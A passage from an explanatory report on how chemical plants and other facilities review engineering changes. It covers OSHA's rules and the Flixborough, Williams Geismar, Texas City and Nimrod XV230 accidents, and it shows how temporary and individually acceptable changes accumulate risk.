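OSHA requires employers, before the affected part of the process starts up, to inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose tasks the change affects. The trainer can pass on only what the review has found. If the reviewers had set a lower maximum pressure for the bypass, the technicians who vented the gas would have needed to know it. Nobody had identified such a limit, so the trainer could have told the operators only that one reactor had been removed.

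The plant's diagrams, operating procedures and other safety information also need correcting, because the next team to study the plant will rely on them. OSHA requires the employer to update these documents "accordingly", but its paragraph on management of change sets no deadline.

Before hazardous chemicals enter the modified plant, the employer carries out a pre-startup safety review to compare the finished work with the approved design. OSHA's standard requires the employer to confirm that the construction matches the design specification, adequate procedures are in place, the modification has met the requirements for change review, and the operators have completed their training. The best way to check the construction is to walk along the pipe with the approved drawing. The review is compulsory only for modifications significant enough to alter the written process safety information,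 so a change to an operating procedure alone may not trigger it.

An honest reviewer could not have approved the bypass at this step, because there was no design specification to compare it with. The reviewer would also have asked for a strength test record and found only a leak test, done at a pressure below the relief setting. The step can fail if reviewers do it from a desk, or if they confirm that a pipe matches its drawing without asking whether the drawing is sound.

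The last step, close-out, comes after start-up. Somebody checks that the remaining actions are finished, the final drawings are in the files and the stores hold the right spare parts. Mundy suggests that managers count the permanent changes still open six months after they were made. The main danger is that an action necessary for safety is put off until after start-up. For example, a tracking system would have kept the area engineer's proposed support for the bypass from being forgotten, but only a rule that certain actions must be complete before start-up would have got it built in time.

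### Would a modern review have stopped the bypass?

Turney thinks a change system like the one in the 1975 article, together with the sound design principles the Court recommended, "would almost certainly have prevented the disaster". This seems right, but some steps in the system would have done more than others to prevent it.

The most dependable barrier is the strength test, which a pre-startup reviewer would have required. If the Court was right about such a test, the assembly would have broken during it, whatever the people who approved the assembly believed about bellows. The reserved signature comes next, since it would have held up approval while the post was vacant. The technical basis and the hazard review are weaker barriers. They would probably have exposed the missing calculation, but only a competent mechanical engineer could have supplied the right one or recognised that the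 existing one was wrong.

Turney has doubts about this dependence on a particular person and questions whether the systems that experts now advocate would fully cope with the unplanned changes at the root of the disaster. Nypro had no mechanical engineer because its works engineer had resigned, and Turney points out that a resignation "would not necessarily trigger" a change review. A planned reorganisation has a date and a sponsor, so somebody can fill in a form before it happens, but when a person leaves, falls ill or has an accident, the company may notice the lost competence only when it needs it. Mundy makes much the same point about today's industry, where companies still manage personnel changes inconsistently.

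The procedure would have stopped the pipe if competent people had operated it, but it might not have detected that the competent person had left. Turney recommends resilience, meaning that an organisation should be able to cover for the loss of any one person, with consultants if necessary. Nypro had such cover in Hughes, but nobody at the meeting thought the job needed an expert. A compulsory signature is a cruder solution but a better one here, since it doesn't depend on people recognising the limits of their own knowledge.

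### Late and incomplete reviews: Williams Geismar

On 13 June 2013 a heat exchanger burst at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two employees. Another 167 people reported injuries. The CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces the accident to a modification made 12 years earlier. The plant had change reviews, pre-startup reviews and periodic hazard analyses, and people there recognised that the modification was a change.

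The exchanger was one of two reboilers that heated a column separating propylene from propane. Hot water ran through tubes inside a steel shell and boiled the propane around them. In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran at once with no valves between them and the column, so a relief valve on top of the column protected both shells. But the water left deposits in the tubes, and the company had to stop the column to clean them. In 2000 the managers approved $270,000 for valves on six exchangers, including these two, so that one reboiler could run while the other was clean and on standby.

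The new valves did what the company wanted, but they also made it possible to shut off a reboiler from the relief valve. As at Flixborough, a relief valve that nobody had altered no longer protected part of the plant.

Williams installed the valves in early 2001, during a shutdown that ended on 20 February. It carried out the pre-startup safety review on 1 February but did not open the change review until 2 March, and managers approved it on 6 April. By then the plant had been running with the new valves for more than six weeks. Williams did the reviews in the wrong order, since one purpose of a pre-startup review is to confirm that the change review is complete.

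Both reviews were poor. The change form passed from department to department, and each answered the checklist questions with "yes", "no" or "n/a". The reviewers answered that the new valves did not need to be locked open, that the existing operating procedures were adequate and that the change did not need a process hazard analysis. But the plant had only a generic procedure for starting a reboiler, which assumed that the process fluid was inside the tubes. In these two reboilers it was outside. The checklist listed locking valves open as a protection against excess pressure, but not fitting a relief valve to each reboiler, which would have been better.

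The pre-startup form had 21 questions. Managers approved it even though reviewers had left several of the important ones blank, including whether a hazard analysis was complete and whether the path to the relief valves was open.

Williams had further chances to find the mistake. Later in 2001, a hazard analysis team considered what would happen if the valves were closed but foresaw only a minor upset. In 2006 another team realised that the reboilers might lack protection and recommended that the company consider locking open at least one valve on each. An outside engineer gave a similar warning in 2008. Williams marked the 2006 recommendation as complete in January 2010, although workers had locked open a valve only on the reboiler in use. Fitting the lock was itself a change, and nobody reviewed it. The 2011 hazard analysis team relied on the company's records and listed locked valves on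 both reboilers as an existing safeguard.

By the day of the accident, the idle reboiler had been offline for 16 months. Liquid propane had entered the shell, perhaps through a leaking valve, and no instrument showed that it was there. The flow of hot water had fallen, and a supervisor investigating the problem probably opened the water valves on the idle reboiler. The propane warmed and expanded until it filled the shell. The pressure then rose very quickly, and the shell burst about three minutes later. The CSB estimates that it failed at a pressure between 674 and 1,212 psig, compared with a maximum allowable working pressure of 300 psig.

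The lateness of the change review may not have been decisive, though it is the most striking fact in the record. The same people using the same checklist in January would probably have given the same answers. Lateness can still affect a review, because a reviewer who finds a serious hazard in a running plant has to argue for shutting it down. The hazard was not especially obscure, and the 2006 team found it when it looked specifically at protection against excess pressure. Even that team recommended a weak safeguard, partly because its facilitator thought both reboilers ran at the same time. Guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, cited by the CSB, puts the chance that a relief valve fails when needed at 1%, compared with 10% for a lock on a manual valve.

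After the accident, Williams fitted a relief valve to each reboiler and replaced the green folder with a meeting where all departments discuss the change together. An employee told the CSB that one person's question now prompts another's, and that the group can refer a difficult change to a full HAZOP. The CSB favours this approach, but it would not necessarily have prevented the explosion at Flixborough, where six people made the decision in a meeting and all missed the same thing.

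### What the rules require

The two American federal rules are almost identical. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule applies OSHA's five considerations to Program 3, its most demanding tier. The CSB notes a weakness in both rules, which require the company to consider how a change affects safety and health but do not state that the review is meant to identify and control new hazards. Williams's written procedure went further than the law.

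Washington State's refinery rule, in force since 27 December 2024, is more specific. A refinery must consider whether a change creates a new process safety hazard or worsens an existing one. It must use qualified people and methods suited to the hazard, complexity and type of change, and its procedures must cover temporary pipe repairs. It must also update its operating procedures before making the change. Before a major change, it must carry out a damage mechanism review, which examines how equipment may corrode, crack or otherwise weaken, or review an existing one. It must also perform a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis, in which it looks first for ways to remove a hazard and considers locks and procedures last.

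The first of these two extra studies would have drawn attention to the unexplained crack at Flixborough, and the second would have favoured relief valves over locks at Geismar. But the rule covers only refineries, so it would not have applied to either plant.

The European Union's Seveso III directive, adopted in 2012, requires operators to have a safety management system that includes procedures for planning modifications, but it has no equivalent of OSHA's list of considerations. If a modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the operator must review its safety documents before making it, update them where necessary and inform the regulator of the updates. The American provisions on change require no such advance notice. Under Seveso III, however, the operator still has to judge whether a modification could have significant consequences, and Nypro's managers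 would have said that theirs could not.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes to withdraw or narrow many of the requirements the US agency added to its Risk Management Program rule in 2024. The agency later extended the comment period to 11 May. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that a final rule was expected later in the year, but none appears to have been issued by early December. Until one is, the 2024 requirements remain in law, as Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains, and companies have to comply with most of them by 10 May 2027.

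The proposal would not amend the sections on change review or pre-startup review, but it does affect the documents that reviewers use. In 2019 the agency deleted an explicit duty to keep Program 3 safety information "up to date", reasoning that the change rule already required updates. It restored the words in 2024 and now proposes to keep them, describing the duty as continuing. A separate duty is useful because an update that depends on a change review will not happen if nobody recognised the change.

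Other parts of the proposal could weaken change review indirectly. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the agency plans to delete the requirements for anonymous reporting systems and for authority to stop work. A worker who sees a plant about to restart with an unreviewed pipe might want to use either. The agency would also require the analysis of safer technologies only for newly built processes, so a company modifying an existing one would not have to do it.

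None of the four sets of provisions on change requires a reviewer to consider how a modification interacts with earlier ones. Washington's test of whether a change worsens an existing hazard comes closest, but the state does not specify a baseline for the comparison. OSHA requires employers to update the documents after each change. The updated documents give the next reviewer an accurate picture of the current plant, but no reason to check how much the plant has changed since the original hazard analysis.

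## Temporary changes and disabled safeguards

When a leak starts on a Saturday night, the company can't wait two weeks for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). It can shut the plant down or make a temporary change, a modification approved for a limited period, after which someone must remove it or review it again. Companies often review temporary changes less thoroughly than permanent ones, and emergency approval procedures postpone the fuller review until more engineers are available.

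Another argument for a lighter review is that temporary changes add risk for less time. If a modification adds a risk of *r* accidents a year, the chance that it causes one within *t* years is roughly *rt*, when *rt* is small. A clamp that stays on a leaking pipe for two weeks adds about 1/26 of the risk it would add in a year. The company learns less about *r* from a quick review, and the expiry date is meant to compensate by keeping *t* small.

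The argument fails if *r* is large, as it was for the Flixborough bypass, and a quick review is a poor way to tell whether *r* is large. Regulators don't treat a short life as sufficient grounds for a lighter review. OSHA applies its change provisions to temporary changes too. Its guidance allows a simple checklist for changes with minor, well-understood effects, whether they are temporary or permanent. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, is stricter about a reactor's operating limits. Its 2022 guidance requires the same assessment and approval for a temporary alteration as for a permanent one, and the agency prefers a permanent solution where a reasonable one exists.

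### When the time limit expires

When the date arrives, the company can remove the change, make it permanent or extend it.

Someone has to go and check that a temporary change has been removed. OSHA expects companies to use the change procedure to make sure that equipment and operating procedures return to their original condition. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) reports that, in a programme of refinery inspections that began in 2007, the agency found that some employers' procedures set no time limit for temporary changes, while others set one but did not keep to it. Some employers had not reviewed temporary changes at all, including the use of a shed as a control room during work on the main one.

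Before making the change permanent, the company should give it the full review that it skipped. The reviewers need to compare it with the original equipment and ask whether they would choose this design if starting afresh. That is hard when the clamp is already in place, production depends on it and it hasn't leaked.

Extending a temporary change takes the least work, sometimes only a new date and a signature. Suppose a manager approves a clamp for 90 days, until a planned shutdown, and the shutdown keeps slipping. After four 90-day extensions, the clamp has been approved for 450 days. Each time, the manager had to decide only whether another 90 days was tolerable, and could point to the clamp's good record. But that record is weak evidence, because a clamp with a 10% chance of failing each year has about an 88% chance of surviving 450 days. Nobody decided that a clamp was acceptable for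 15 months or did the review that such a decision would have needed.

Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, of the Health and Safety Laboratory, the British regulator's research arm, describe this way of thinking in *Creeping Changes* (2015), drawing on Andrew Hopkins's study of the Texas City refinery explosion. Running for a few more hours without a safety system adds little risk, but it is hard to know how long the degraded state will last, and the longer it lasts, the more normal it seems.

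NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, calls repeatedly postponing repair dates "re-setting the clock" and generally discourages it (*Operational Risk Assessment*, 2025). If an operator doesn't intend to restore a safeguard within a "relatively short" period, NOPSEMA expects a revised safety case, the document in which the operator argues that the facility is safe. The principle is right, but "relatively short" is vague. A firmer rule would count the days from when the temporary measure was first installed and require a full review after a fixed number of days, regardless of extensions.

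### Running with a safeguard out of service

Some temporary changes begin when a safeguard that the plant's hazard analysis relied on, such as a fire pump or a gas detector, fails. Offshore operators use an operational risk assessment to decide whether to keep running. They compare the risk of operating with the impaired safeguard against the normal risk and look for temporary measures to compensate. NOPSEMA adapted its version from guidance that the British trade body Oil & Gas UK, now OEUK, published in 2012. OEUK's *Operational Risk Assessment (ORA)* describes the principles as applicable to other industries with similar risks.

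If a fire-water pump fails, the installation manager first follows any rules written in advance for that failure, which may require a shutdown or restrict certain work. A manager who isn't confident that the remaining safeguards are enough should stop the affected operations until a team has studied the problem. The team should include onshore specialists and some of the workers exposed to the risk.

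The team describes exactly what has failed and which major accidents the pump helps to control. It then estimates how severe and how likely those accidents would be without compensating measures. With one pump out of service, the deluge system, which sprays equipment during a fire, may have too little water, and people could die. NOPSEMA does not accept a low likelihood as a reason to continue without effective compensating measures.

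The team chooses these measures in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is to shut down the affected equipment, the second is an engineered substitute, such as a hired pump, and the third is a ban on work that could start a fire. Extra human vigilance is the last resort because people fail more often than automatic systems. The team records why it rejected the better options, estimates the risk again with the measures in place, and recommends running or stopping. If a manager with enough authority approves, the assessment gets a validity period, and each new shift has to learn about it.

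The procedure is sensible, but teams often carry it out while production is at stake. NOPSEMA warns against using an assessment to justify a decision to continue that has already been made. More practically, it advises operators to plan early for foreseeable losses, such as a fire pump, a lifeboat or an emergency shutdown valve, when there is no pressure to restart. They still have to check the plan when the loss occurs, because other safeguards may also be out of service.

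### Several impaired safeguards at once

A hypothetical platform has three open assessments. A gas detector has failed, so an operator patrols the area with a portable one. An emergency shutdown valve no longer closes automatically, so the same operator would close it by hand. One of the two fire pumps is broken, so the manager has banned welding and is relying on the other. Each arrangement may be reasonable alone, but in a gas leak the operator would have to find the gas and then perhaps walk through it to reach the valve, with half the usual fire water available if the gas ignited.

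Under NOPSEMA's method for assessing combined risk, the team first checks whether any other open assessment relies on the safeguard that has just failed. It then adds defects that may have no assessment of their own, such as temporary repairs and overdue maintenance on safety equipment. It separately checks whether, in an emergency, the crew could carry out all the measures that depend on people, and it considers what other work is under way. Finally, it judges whether the combined risk is still as low as reasonably practicable, the standard the operator must meet. Managers offshore and onshore therefore need an overview of every open assessment, grouped, for instance, by type of safeguard or area of the platform.

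The last step still requires judgement, and it gets harder quickly as the list grows. Five open assessments make 10 pairs that could interact, and 20 make 190. Some dangerous combinations, like the one on the invented platform, involve three assessments. Grouping helps because it brings together the impairments that relate to the same fire or leak.

The British trade body OEUK has separate guidance on this problem, the *Cumulative Risk Guidelines*. *Managing cumulative risk*, a notice from the Aberdeen chamber of commerce (AGCC), describes chapters on assessing cumulative risk, suggested methods and step-by-step examples. The guidelines define a deviation broadly, as any equipment, procedure or person unable to function as well as intended. Maintenance backlogs and poorly planned changes both count. This definition covers more than a list of open risk assessments, which would probably leave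 out an inexperienced supervisor. If deviations increase the potential for harm, the operator must identify all practicable alternative or additional measures.

Goff and colleagues found that practice often falls short of such methods. Their evidence comes from British offshore inspections and workshops with people in the industry, so it shows what kinds of problem occur but not how often. Companies sometimes used operational risk assessments to manage a maintenance backlog. As a result, several safeguards might be unfit for use at once, and temporary repairs became semi-permanent. Assessments stayed open because there were no spare parts or skilled staff, or because the repair no longer seemed urgent once a workaround was in place. Some assessments were also interlinked, and Goff and colleagues report that their cumulative effect was hard to assess.

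Workshop participants thought the problem was worse in companies with a "deferral culture", where managers chose quick fixes without considering how they added up. They wanted a strong technical authority, a specialist who can take a longer view than the managers responsible for production. But some impairments never reach a specialist. On one installation, inspectors photographed a scaffolding pole directly in front of a deluge nozzle, where it stopped the water from protecting a pressure vessel. The scaffolders probably did not realise they had disabled a safeguard.

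### The trailers at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid passed through the relief valves into a drum and out of a stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that all 15 people killed had been in or around temporary office trailers. BP had put the trailers there for a maintenance shutdown of a different unit across the road.

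The trailers stood there mainly because it was convenient. Each one was temporary, but putting trailers there had become a permanent practice. Goff and colleagues write that the refinery had used the area for trailers during shutdowns for 30 years, whereas the CSB says only "for years". In 2002 workers installed utilities there for trailers, and nobody removed the utilities. By 2004 the refinery had 122 trailers with room for about 800 people.

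BP's policy required a change review, with a hazard analysis, for every newly sited structure. The review team used a checklist to identify any trailer that would be within 350 feet (107 metres) of a process unit, and had to analyse its position using a workbook that the refinery had inherited from its former owner, Amoco. The 350-foot threshold did not itself rule out a closer site.

On 27 September 2004 a team filled in the form for the first trailer, a double-width office. They correctly answered that it would be within 350 feet of two units. But none of them had been trained to use the workbook, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured its distance from a warehouse instead. Contractors moved in that November, although two actions from the review were still open and the superintendent of the unit that later exploded never approved the change. In January and February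 2005 BP placed nine more trailers in the same area without any change review. Users of the workbook were supposed to treat a cluster of trailers as one building, but only the first trailer had been reviewed, so nobody considered how many people the whole group would hold.

Goff and colleagues attribute the flawed risk assessment partly to incompetence and partly to confirmation bias. The CSB's account supports incompetence more clearly than confirmation bias, because the team never did the siting analysis that such a bias could have influenced.

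A competent analysis might still have approved the trailers. Industry guidance at the time normally measured occupancy as an annual average, with thresholds of 200 to 400 person-hours a week. If 20 people work 50 hours a week in a trailer for eight weeks, they spend 1,000 person-hours there each week, but the annual average is only about 154, below even the lower threshold. Averaging made a short, crowded use look like a small risk, although the people inside were exposed to the full force of any explosion in those weeks. The 350-foot distance was also too short. EHS Today's *CSB* quotes an investigator as saying that people were hurt inside trailers up to 479 feet from the drum. The nearest trailer was 121 feet from the unit, according to the CSB.

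Some people had noticed the danger. In the summer of 2003, BP staff exchanged emails about whether trailers used during shutdowns needed different sites or explosion-proof construction. In September 2004, someone emailed the refinery's process safety manager to point out that the workbook dealt poorly with vapour cloud explosions and with trailers that held many people for a short time. The refinery dismissed the concern because its checklist called for a distance of 350 feet, where the risk of a death was supposedly very low.

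An expiry date would not have prevented the deaths, because BP planned to remove the first trailer at the end of April 2005, more than five weeks after the explosion. Even if BP had removed every trailer on time, it could have brought new ones to the same place for the next shutdown, each with its own short-term approval, so time limits on individual changes would not have ended the practice.

Several safeguards on the unit were also out of order that day. The tower's level transmitter gave a false reading, its separate high-level alarm failed, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to use. The dirty sight glass also kept technicians from calibrating the transmitter properly. An earlier safety review had concluded that overfilling was not credible because the transmitter and alarm would prevent it. A vent valve on the tower was also known to be faulty,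 which should have stopped the start-up under BP's own procedures. The CSB did not find that the valve contributed directly to the overfilling.

### Caps, registers and bans

Operators can limit how many temporary changes may be open at once. Slides on IAEA requirements from Tokai University (2025) list temporary modifications "limited in time and number" among the key points. If the cap is ten, a manager who wants an eleventh has to close one first, which gives somebody a reason to finish an old repair. But a cap counts every change equally, and ten bypassed gauges may matter less than two broken fire pumps. Staff who are close to the limit may also put several changes on one form or stop reporting them. NOPSEMA advises operators to track the number of open assessments and keep it low, but warns that the number alone may not show how much the risk has increased. A limit for each hazard,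 such as a shutdown when two safeguards against the same fire are impaired, would reflect the risk better.

A register of open changes helps only if somebody reads it as a whole. The IAEA recommends that one team receive all modification requests and track them to completion, and that reviewers check how a major change might interact with others. At Texas City, such a team could have seen that ten trailers stood beside a unit about to restart with a faulty vent valve, though it would not have seen defects that nobody had reported.

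The case for caps and registers rests on this kind of reasoning. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of accident rates at plants with and without them.

After the explosion, BP adopted a simpler rule banning occupied trailers from areas vulnerable to explosions, even if this means putting them outside the refinery. The ban doesn't depend on a team's ability to use a workbook, and repetition can't weaken it in the same way. A ban suits trailers because people can do office work elsewhere, whereas a broken fire pump has to be dealt with where it is. The American Petroleum Institute now has separate guidance on portable buildings, but OSHA's inspectors still found refineries that could not show that theirs were safely located.

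Australian offshore law also requires an operator to revise its safety case if a series of increases in risk is significant when taken together, regardless of the number of changes. The regulator, NOPSEMA, interprets a significant cumulative change as one likely to alter the basis on which it accepted the safety case. The operator therefore has to compare the installation with the one described in the accepted safety case, not just with its condition before the latest repair.

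## How individually acceptable changes add up

A plant can become dangerous through a series of changes that were each acceptable when managers approved them. Part of this problem is creeping change, which Goff and colleagues define as an accumulation of small, often unnoticed changes that together amount to a significant one, made without a hazard study. They also warn that changes which have each passed a review can still interact if the reviewers did not look carefully at their effects.

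### Small increases

Suppose that a company accepts any change that raises the risk of a major accident by no more than 2% over its level just before the change (an illustrative figure). If the original risk is *R*₀ and each of *n* changes uses the whole allowance, the risk becomes

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ × 1.02ⁿ.

If each change raises the risk by 2%, the risk after 50 changes is about 2.7 times the original, but no reviewer has had to decide whether a 170% increase was acceptable.

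A 2% increase is also far too small for a hazard study to detect. Many companies sort accident frequencies into bands that each span a factor of ten, so the frequency could stay in the same band after all 50 changes. Raising the risk tenfold would take 117 such changes.

The formula assumes that every change makes the plant more dangerous, but many changes make it safer. If 30 of the 50 raise the risk by 2% and the other 20 lower it by 2%, the final risk is only about 1.2 times the original. With 25 of each, they almost cancel out. Small changes therefore add up to a large change in risk only if most of them move it in the same direction. This is plausible at a plant where people propose changes mainly to raise output or cut costs, because the savings are easy to see and a slight loss of safety isn't. At a company that steadily replaces old equipment with better designs, risk may fall.

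### Several weakened safeguards

Total risk can rise much faster when the changes affect safeguards against the same accident. Suppose a tank has three independent safeguards against overflowing, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed (the numbers are illustrative). The chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

The company now decides to test one safeguard less often, so that it fails 3 times in 100. The reviewer accepts this because the other two remain. Over the next few years, two more reviewers accept the same deterioration in the other safeguards for the same reason. Each reviewer sees a threefold rise in risk, but the chance of losing all three safeguards is now 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 27 in a million, 27 times the original figure.

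Outdated records make this harder to catch. If the company's limit is 10 in a million, a third reviewer who knows about both earlier changes will calculate 27 in a million and refuse the new one. If the reviewer relies on records that still show the other two safeguards failing once in 100 times, the result will be 3 in a million and the reviewer will approve it.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a power cut disables all three on one in every 1,000 occasions when they are needed. The chance of losing them all is then about 1,001 in a million before the changes and 1,027 in a million afterwards. The changes raise the risk by less than 3%, but only because it was already about a thousand times as high as the company thought.

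### Interactions between changes

Some changes are harmless separately and dangerous together. Fifty changes form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and a review of one change rarely examines any of them. Suppose that one pair in 500 is dangerous and that the pairs are independent of one another (both assumptions are invented). The chance that at least one dangerous pair exists after *n* changes is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

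This is about 9% after 10 changes and 91% after 50.

In a real plant, most pairs of changes can't interact because the equipment is too far apart or does unrelated jobs. If the 50 changes are spread evenly over ten units, only 100 pairs lie within the same unit. Sorting changes by location therefore makes the search manageable, although it will miss a connection between two systems that nobody thought were related.

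Harmful interactions can involve a change that looks like an improvement. Goff and colleagues give the example of falling pressure in an offshore process, which can slow the flow enough for material to settle or fluid to stagnate in parts of the pipework. The effect may be worse if the equipment has also deteriorated with age. The European safety encyclopaedia OSHwiki notes that a change may do harm only after a later change, and that such combinations are much easier to identify in hindsight.

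### Rolling and fixed comparison

Reviewers can notice accumulated risk only if they compare the plant with an early enough version of itself. Reviewers using a rolling comparison judge each change against the plant as the previous change left it, while those using a fixed comparison judge it together with all earlier changes against one approved reference state.

Let *R*₀ be the risk in the reference state and *d* the largest increase that the company allows. A rolling comparison requires *R*ᵢ ≤ *R*ᵢ₋₁ + *d* for each change *i*, so after *n* changes the risk may have risen by as much as *nd*. A fixed comparison requires *R*ᵢ ≤ *R*₀ + *d*, so the total rise can never exceed *d*, however many changes the company makes. The difference is easy to see in the example of the three safeguards:

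| Safeguards weakened | Chance that all three fail | Rise over the previous state | Rise over the original state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 in a million | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Two | 9 in a million | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Three | 27 in a million | 3-fold | 27-fold |

If the company allowed up to a fourfold rise, all three changes would pass a rolling comparison, but the second would fail a fixed one.

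The total increase in risk is at most *nd*, and reaches it only if every change uses its full allowance and none makes the plant safer. A rolling comparison can be stricter than a fixed one after a large improvement, because it starts from the improved state and the next change can raise the risk by no more than *d*. Under a fixed comparison, a single change could undo the whole improvement and add *d* as well. A company that wants to keep its improvements needs to use both tests, or tighten the fixed reference whenever the plant gets safer.

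A fixed comparison also takes more work, because reviewers have to recalculate the risk of the whole system instead of adding up the earlier estimates. In the safeguards example, three reviewers working from the original figures would each estimate an increase of 2 in a million, for a total of 7 in a million, when the true figure is 27. The comparison also needs a well-documented reference state, and it fails if managers can reset the reference whenever they reach the limit. Rules that cap total change still need some form of fixed comparison. Statisticians have found a similar drift in the repeated approval of updates to AI systems.

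People also make rolling comparisons informally. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for people getting so used to breaking their own safety rules that they stop noticing. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, as Goff and colleagues describe it, fits this pattern. The design required that no debris come off at launch, but NASA had to replace 300 damaged tiles after Columbia's first flight, and foam broke off the external tank on 65 of the 79 flights for which there are photographs. Foam loss seemed more normal after each safe landing, and NASA came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights. In 2003, hot gas entered a wing through damage from a foam strike, and all seven astronauts died. NASA had in effect compared each flight with previous flights instead of with the design requirement, which was still in place.

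### Modification chains

Sometimes one change creates the need for the next. A company modifies its plant, later discovers an unforeseen consequence, and deals with it by making another modification, which has consequences of its own. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer, called such a sequence a modification chain. *Modification chains* (Kletz, 1986) presents typical examples and ideas for preventing them. In 1975, Kletz was safety adviser to the petrochemicals division of the British company ICI. Nearly every week from that February, managers and engineers in the division met to discuss incidents in which modifications had produced unforeseen results. Kletz wrote that the same principles applied to changes of catalyst, raw material or operating conditions.

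One change can create the need for another. At Flixborough, staff sprayed a leak with cooling water. If the metallurgists were right, nitrates in that water cracked a reactor, which staff then replaced with the bypass. At Geismar, the new reboiler valves created the need for a lock.

Chains of modifications are hard to stop because each new modification can be cheaper than reversing the original change. Suppose a change saves a company £100,000, and reversing it would lose the whole saving. When a problem appears that a £40,000 modification would fix, the company sensibly makes the modification. It does the same when a second and a third problem appear, each also costing £40,000 to fix. By then it has spent £120,000 to protect a £100,000 saving, and it has three more modifications that could interact with the rest of the plant.

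Reviewers can look for a chain of changes by asking why the plant needs the new one. If an earlier change created the need, they should consider undoing it before approving another. They should also add up the money already spent on fixes, since it is a fair guide to how many more may follow.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The best-documented case of accumulated change comes from military aviation. Nimrod XV230, a maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner, entered service with the Royal Air Force in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was supporting ground troops in Afghanistan. About 90 seconds after it finished refuelling in mid-air, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

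The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and published the results as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design flaws that the manufacturers introduced at three stages over about 20 years:

- In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight.
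- In about 1979, British Aerospace connected a supplementary conditioning pack, which provided extra cooling for the aircraft's equipment and needed more hot ducting.
- In about 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. The RAF had first added this ability in 1982 for the Falklands War.

JPT's *A "Normal" Accident* explains how these features combined. The hot duct ran through the bottom of a bay beside a fuel tank, close to a tangle of fuel pipes and where spilt fuel could collect. Its surface was hot enough to ignite jet fuel without a spark. If a tank was overfilled, valves released fuel outside the aircraft. On the ground this fuel fell harmlessly onto the tarmac, but in flight it blew along the side of the aircraft and some got in through gaps between the panels. Refuelling in the air also used higher flow rates and pressures, which made overfilling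 and leaks more likely. Pressure surges when valves closed may have exceeded the 110 psig the pipe couplings were designed for, but nobody analysed the surges until after the accident.

This was an interaction between the hot-air and fuel systems, which had unrelated purposes. The overflow valves worked as designed, but the modification had changed where the fuel went. To catch this in 1989, a reviewer would have had to ask where the overflow would go in flight and then check a duct that was already 20 years old. A comparison with a fixed baseline, the 1969 aircraft, would have shown that refuelling in the air was new, but it would not have prompted questions about the duct, which was already part of that baseline.

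Nimrod shows more clearly how a design flaw can stay in service for decades and become more dangerous when somebody changes another system. It is only partly an example of acceptable changes adding up, because Haddon-Cave regarded all three modifications as flawed designs. A good reviewer might have rejected the original duct simply because it ran so close to the fuel pipes.

#### The rise in fuel leaks

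The aircraft's fuel system had more than 400 couplings with flexible seals, which leaked more and more often. According to JPT, the rate rose from 0.5 leaks per 1,000 flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000. Goff and colleagues report that the number of leaks rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year. Both figures can be right if the fleet was flying fewer hours, in which case the number of leaks understated the seals' deterioration.

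The Chemical Engineer attributes the fourfold rise to XV230 alone, but this can't be right if the other figures are correct. At 3.5 leaks per 1,000 hours, a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 11,000 hours to have 40 leaks, and a year has only 8,760 hours, so the number must refer to the whole fleet.

The RAF missed the rise because nobody analysed the trend. Engineers dealt with each leak as a separate incident and thought leaks were inevitable on a large old aircraft. They relied on keeping fuel away from anything that could ignite it, which nobody could guarantee. The trend would also have been hard to see from one year to the next. A sevenfold rise over 20 years is about 10% a year. When the fleet had about ten leaks a year, that meant one more leak than the year before, and chance could easily move the total by three or four. A comparison with the figures for 1980 would have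 made the rise obvious.

According to FlightGlobal, the RAF's board of inquiry found that the fire risk from leaks had been known since the mid-1980s, but that the service had later underestimated or forgotten it.

The leaks have become a standard example of creeping change, but they may not have caused the fire. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so investigators worked mainly from photographs and recordings. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was the second most likely source. The Chemical Engineer therefore overstates the evidence when it attributes the fire to the accumulation of leaks. There is stronger evidence for the interaction between the refuelling equipment and the hot duct.

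#### Missed chances to look at the whole aircraft

Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. A safety case covers the whole aircraft as it is, so it should find dangerous combinations however gradually they arose. Haddon-Cave thought this one was the best opportunity to find the flaws and that, if it had been done competently, it would have prevented the accident.

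BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", including the risk of fire from the hot duct. The ministry's team later classed that risk as tolerable. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

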